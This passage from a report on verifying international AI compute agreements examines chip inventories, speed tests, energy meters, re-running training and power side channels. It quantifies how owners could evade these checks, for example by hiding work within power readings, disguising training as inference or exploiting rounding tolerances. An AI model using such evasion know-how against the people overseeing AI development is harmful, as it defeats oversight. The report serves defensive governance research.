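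| Energy | Independent meters | Power supply of the racks and the site | Meters are standard; hidden work tested on one GPU model |
| Use | Re-running a random sample of the work | Records, code, model weights, suitable hardware | Exact repeats on one type of Nvidia GPU; full scheme only proposed |

### Number and identity

An inventory would list every chip's serial number, model and location. An inspector would pick entries at random and check that the chips are there, then pick racks at random and check that their chips are in the list. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the list has 100,000 entries or a million. A few missing chips would probably escape notice, but they would not matter much, because a large training run needs a great many chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes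 this argument for random audits.

Checking the list cannot reveal chips at a site the inspector does not know about. To find them, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from factory to destruction, using inspections, cameras and identification marks that are hard to copy. The inspector would start from production records. Suppose a foundry processed 2,000 wafers of an accelerator and got 60 working chips from each, or 120,000 in total. If the owner declares 100,000, the inspector should ask what happened to the other 20,000. Some may have failed during packaging, and the packaging company's records would show how many. Memory deliveries give a third count, because 100,000 chips with six stacks of HBM each need 600,000 stacks. Unlike an estimate from financial records, this method does not require guessing a price.

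*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes registering chip factories as well as data centres and chips. Inspectors would visit production lines at random to look for unregistered chips, and check that registered owners still had their chips. Inspecting production should be easier for custom accelerators than for many other goods, because only a few foundries can make them. But inspectors would need access to foundries in more than one country, including SMIC's for Huawei's newer chips.

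Inspection is the check closest to being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which compares countries' declarations of nuclear material with its own inspections. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this is how the agency found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s.

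Chips already in use are harder to trace because nobody kept tracking records when they left the factory. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could still find out where many of them are and who owns them. They consider satellite images and searches for suspicious sites useful but insufficient, since an owner could hide a data centre or spread its chips across many small ones.

### Speed

An inspector can test a chip's declared speed by bringing a workload, watching the chip run it, timing the run and checking the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The inspector sends a series of large matrix multiplications, which a slower processor could not finish in time, and uses the average time per round to decide whether the chip's rate is at least a set minimum.

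Testing a chip in front of an inspector establishes only a lower limit on its maximum speed. If the chip performs 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the test, its peak is at least that high. The peak may be much higher if the software is poor, the clock is set low or part of the chip is idle, and the inspector cannot easily tell whether any of this is deliberate.

Whether a minimum is enough depends on what the owner wants to prove. A cloud company that promises a customer a certain speed has to show that its chips are at least that fast, and a timed run does this well. An owner subject to a cap or an export limit gains from a low rating, so the inspector needs to know that the chip is no faster than declared. For example, the American rule on chip exports to China requires an independent laboratory to confirm the performance of chips whose TPP has to stay below 21,000, but a benchmark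 that reached 15,000 would not show that the chip could never reach 25,000.

The inspector can estimate an upper limit from the die area and manufacturing process, which restrict how many arithmetic units fit on the chip. Suppose an owner declares a 16-bit peak of 320 trillion operations per second for a chip with 600 square millimetres of logic, made on a process like the H100's. At the H100's performance density of about 19.4, that area would give a TPP of 11,640, or about 730 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Together with the timed run, this puts the peak between 250 and 730 trillion. The declared figure is within this range, but so is one twice as high. The upper limit is not firm, because a designer who gave up more of the GPU's flexibility might fit more arithmetic units into the same area.

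Memory bandwidth sets a tighter limit for some workloads. If the chip has six stacks of HBM that can each deliver 800 gigabytes per second, its total bandwidth cannot exceed 4,800 gigabytes per second. By the roofline calculation, a model with 70 gigabytes of weights could produce at most about 69 tokens per second for a single user, however much arithmetic the chip can do.

If the inspector does not trust the designer's specification, Baker and colleagues suggest a more precise method, in which engineers would remove the layers of a sample chip one by one, photograph each with an electron microscope and work out how many operations the circuits can perform per clock cycle. They could measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. In a TPU v5e, they should find 65,536 multipliers, enough for Google's published peak of 197 trillion operations per second at 1.5 gigahertz.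 At 1.8 gigahertz the same circuits would reach 236 trillion, so the inspector has to know the highest clock speed the chip can sustain, not just its speed during the test.

Chip companies already use this kind of dissection to investigate faults and patent disputes. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so dissecting one is slow unless several teams work on different layers at once. Baker and colleagues propose the method for AI chips but have not tried it.

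### Energy

Independent meters can check a declaration of energy use directly, and they also provide a rough check on the number of chips. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips with a TDP of 500 watts. Servers and network equipment multiply the chips' power by 1.5, and the site's PUE is 1.2:

100,000 × 500 W × 1.5 × 1.2 = 90 MW

If the site's meter reads 140 megawatts, 50 more than the calculation allows, then the declaration or at least one of the three assumptions is wrong. Under the same assumptions, 140 megawatts would supply about 156,000 chips, but the reading does not prove that the owner has 56,000 undeclared ones.

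If only one assumption were wrong, the error would have to be large to explain the whole gap. The chips would have to draw 778 watts each, or the server factor would have to be 2.3, or the PUE 1.87. Smaller errors in all three could also explain it. With 575 watts per chip, a server factor of 1.74 and a PUE of 1.4, the declared 100,000 chips would use 140 megawatts. Epoch AI uses 1.74 for custom chips and 1.4 for operators outside the largest cloud companies, so those values are plausible. The site may also contain ordinary servers or share its electricity supply with a neighboring factory.

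Meters on the racks would help show where the extra power is going. The declared chips and their servers should draw 75 megawatts. If the racks together draw about that much, the extra power is going to cooling or other equipment. If they draw 117 megawatts, the extra power is going into the computers, and the inspector has good reason to open the racks and count the chips.

A reading of 90 megawatts would not be conclusive either, because the 156,000 chips would also draw that much at 64% of full load, which is within the range Epoch AI considers normal for a data centre's average. The calculation gives the site's power at full load, so the inspector should compare it with the highest reading over a long period. An average of 90 megawatts from 100,000 declared chips would be surprising, because they would have to run at full load all the time.

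The meters are ordinary equipment. A few can cover a whole site, and one on each power distribution unit can cover the racks. Baker and colleagues expect that metering every chip separately might require redesigning the server. They also recommend using seals and cameras to reveal tampering, and searching for power cables or generators that bypass the meters. The readings could stay on site, where inspectors would view them under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do. An independent meter avoids relying on the chip's own sensor, but inspectors still need to know the meter's error.

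Turning energy into a number of operations is much harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computing a power reading can rule out if the owner is trying to hide some. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work took place.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the number format and the data. Even in one 16-bit format the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An inspector has to accept any reading that honest work at the top of this range could explain. If the declared work actually used less, the owner has energy to spare for other work:

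hidden work = (declared work × spread in its energy cost + spread in background energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

Both amounts of work are shares of what the chip could do at its 16-bit peak over the same period. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of that capacity. The spread in its cost is 1.09 picojoules. The chip's background power could vary by 41 watts, which is 0.13 picojoules for each operation the chip could have performed. The cheapest hidden operation costs 0.51 picojoules:

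(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

The power reading therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use an 8-bit format, in which the A100 is twice as fast. This is a cautious upper limit, since it may be impossible to combine all the most favourable conditions in one run. In tests, the team hid work equal to as much as 41% of capacity while using the same energy as a run with no hidden work.

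More information would lower the limit on hidden work, but mostly under conditions that an inspector cannot yet meet. If the inspector re-ran the declared work and measured its energy use, the limit would fall from 116% to 34%, but only if the inspector knew the clock speed at which the owner ran the chip. Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing that speed is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 100%. With further assumptions, the limit falls to 5.9%, or to about 3% if a trusted device on site also reports the chip's background power. One of those assumptions is that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads the team measured.

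All of these figures describe a single GPU model and rely on readings from the chip's built-in sensor. The study gives no limit for a facility, where thousands of chips share power and cooling. For a TPU or Trainium chip, someone would first have to measure the energy ranges again, which requires control of the chip and a power reading that cloud customers often do not get.

### Use

A cloud company that rents out its chips has records of who used them and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies could use data they already hold to verify how much compute a customer's work consumed. Amazon could do this for Anthropic's use of Trainium. But Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, with no separate cloud company to verify its figure, so an inspector would have to examine the work itself.

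An inspector could check a large training run by repeating parts of it, since repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original. The developer could save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. The inspector would then choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them and compare the results. If 5% of the intervals are false, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run with 10,000 equal intervals, that would take 0.6% of the original computing. For a service that answers users' questions, the inspector could re-run a random sample of prompts.

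A successful repeat shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result. It doesn't fully prove that the developer did the training, because someone might construct convincing records with fewer resources than training would take. Baker and colleagues therefore list further tests, such as requiring the initial weights and the order of the training data to be random in a way the inspector can check. They warn that researchers have done only limited testing of these defences and that new ways around them may appear.

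Repeating a computation honestly can also give different results. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total then rounds to 1,010. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for checking inference, explains that the order depends on the hardware, the software and the number of users the chip is serving. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that small differences can build up from one training step to the next.

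Using the same hardware and software removes much of this variation. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that outputs matched exactly in every test on two separate H100 machines, with a slowdown of a few per cent. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100. An inspector with the same type of chip could therefore demand an exact match, at least for inference, but one with a different type would have to allow some difference.

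*TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a neural network, so an inspector can compare results from different accelerators. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also accepts small numerical differences when it recomputes selected blocks of training or inference. If honest results on two chips differ by up to 0.1%, a tolerance of 0.05% would reject results from some honest owners, while a tolerance of 1% would allow changes ten times as large as the natural variation.

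Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that an owner could exploit the tolerance allowed for rounding errors, for example by running undeclared requests alongside the declared ones. He proposes reproducing the errors instead, and wrote software that imitates several Nvidia GPUs closely enough to repeat their inference results bit for bit on other hardware. The rounding errors are then evidence of which chip and software the owner used. To do the same for a custom accelerator, an inspector would need to know exactly how the chip rounds and in what order its compiler adds numbers.

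These exact-match results all come from Nvidia GPUs. The closest evidence for a custom accelerator is *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which compares the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 on TPUs, GPUs and CPUs. The model's preferred answer can change between platforms even when the random starting point is the same, so an inspector who compared only the final answer could accuse an honest owner. The study examines reproducibility and does not test a verification system, so it does not provide the tolerances an inspector would need for TPUs.

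Even perfect re-running covers only the work that the owner declared. To look for other work, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the time the chips were running:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × highest plausible utilisation)

In the earlier example, 100,000 Trainium2 chips train a model for 90 days at 20% utilisation, which takes 216 million chip-hours. If the inspector thinks a skilled developer could reach 50%, the declared operations would account for only 86 million chip-hours, or 40% of the total. An honest developer with poor software would then appear to be hiding most of its computing. If the inspector instead assumed 20% and the developer had reached 40%, half of the chips' work could go unnoticed.

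Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could help honest developers improve their utilisation, or look for other signs of what the chips were doing. For Nvidia GPUs, an inspector can compare the declared utilisation with many published results. Far fewer are available for Trainium or Ascend, so the inspector would have to measure similar workloads on the chip.

Power readings may help identify the kind of work, even though they are a poor guide to the amount. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 ten million times per second, in 930 traces of five seconds each. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the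 training under three of the four disguises, even though the disguise being tested was new to it.

Verification is easiest for a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead models the power signal at a facility's meter. Training repeats the same steps at regular intervals, which produces a peak at one frequency in the power data. The model assumes that inference produces no such peak, but a real inference service running on thousands of custom chips might not fit that assumption.

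### How the main proposals differ

The earliest detailed scheme was proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how those weights were produced, and governments would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. The scheme covers large training runs but not consumer devices.

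Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, covering both the training and the use of models, to avoid depending on any one kind of evidence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others. The first consists of security features in the chips. The next two use separate devices, either taps on network cables or sensors such as power meters. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

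*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of agreement that states might make, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work. According to a summary of the same title by IAPS, a think tank, the team made pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make its conclusions more robust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has a narrower aim. Its method would first exclude computers that could not support a large training run, then check that the rest were not being used for one. This reduces the number of sites to inspect but requires an accurate rating for each kind of chip before the inspection begins.

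Work in 2026 has concentrated on individual parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a cluster. The taps would calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector could later ask for part of the traffic and check it against the hash. The taps may suit custom accelerators because they sit outside the cluster and do not depend on the type of chip. So far the design is only schematic. The records could help to reveal undeclared work on a known cluster, but the paper leaves undeclared hardware to other methods.

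### Trade secrets, cost and chip makers

To re-run a training interval, inspectors would need the model's weights, code and data, which are among the most valuable information a company has. For a custom accelerator, they may also need details of the compiler and chip that the designer has kept even from its customers.

The usual reply is that inspectors can check information without taking it away. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the owner keeps the data and the inspector receives only hashes of it. When the inspector picks a sample, the owner enters it into a secure facility, which releases only a result in an agreed format. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the inspector controls the computers while the owner controls what leaves the building. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules credible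 without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

Some practical evidence supports this. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy organisation. But the participants in a pilot want it to succeed, whereas rival states might try to break the protection. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology.

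Taking a chip apart makes secrets harder to protect, because anyone who kept the images could learn the chip's design. The inspector could do the work in a guarded facility and report only the number of arithmetic units and the highest clock speed. Comparing the chip with known ones would reveal less, but the resulting range may be too wide to settle a dispute about a limit, as in the 600-square-millimetre example. A list of chips and sites is less sensitive than information about their use, so owners might agree to a count well before they agreed to anything else.

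The cost of verification depends mostly on how precise the result has to be. Baker and colleagues estimate that a small margin of error might require a sensor or network tap for every data centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. A tap would have to keep a random sample of the traffic because recording everything is impractical. On a connection that carries 100 gigabytes per second, it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Replacing chips that have weak security features would cost far more. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

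That last figure supports using checks that work with existing chips. A site meter and a few hundred random inspections cost little compared with a data centre worth billions of dollars, and they could expose a large false declaration. More expensive checks make sense only if the agreement has to catch small false declarations.

The third objection is that many schemes rely on the company that designed the chip. Shavit's scheme needs software in the chip to save the weights accurately, and a signed report from a chip is only as reliable as the company that controls the signature. This is a particular problem for custom accelerators because the company that designs them often owns them too. If a TPU reported how much work it had done for Google, the inspector would in effect be relying on Google's own account. Nvidia's chips are usually owned by other companies, although Nvidia and the owner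 may be under the same government.

Baker and colleagues reply that separate devices can do much of the checking. Meters and taps can come from suppliers that both sides have examined, and can be simple enough to inspect thoroughly. Re-running work is harder because the inspector would normally want the same type of chip, and the owner may be the only source. The owner could convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware, but the comparison would then have to allow for some difference in the results. The inspector could also emulate the chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

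A dishonest designer would also need many people to keep quiet. An interviewee with chip manufacturing experience said that a change to an existing design normally goes through several approvals and leaves a paper trail, which means many employees would know about it. AI developers also have large teams. Google, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.
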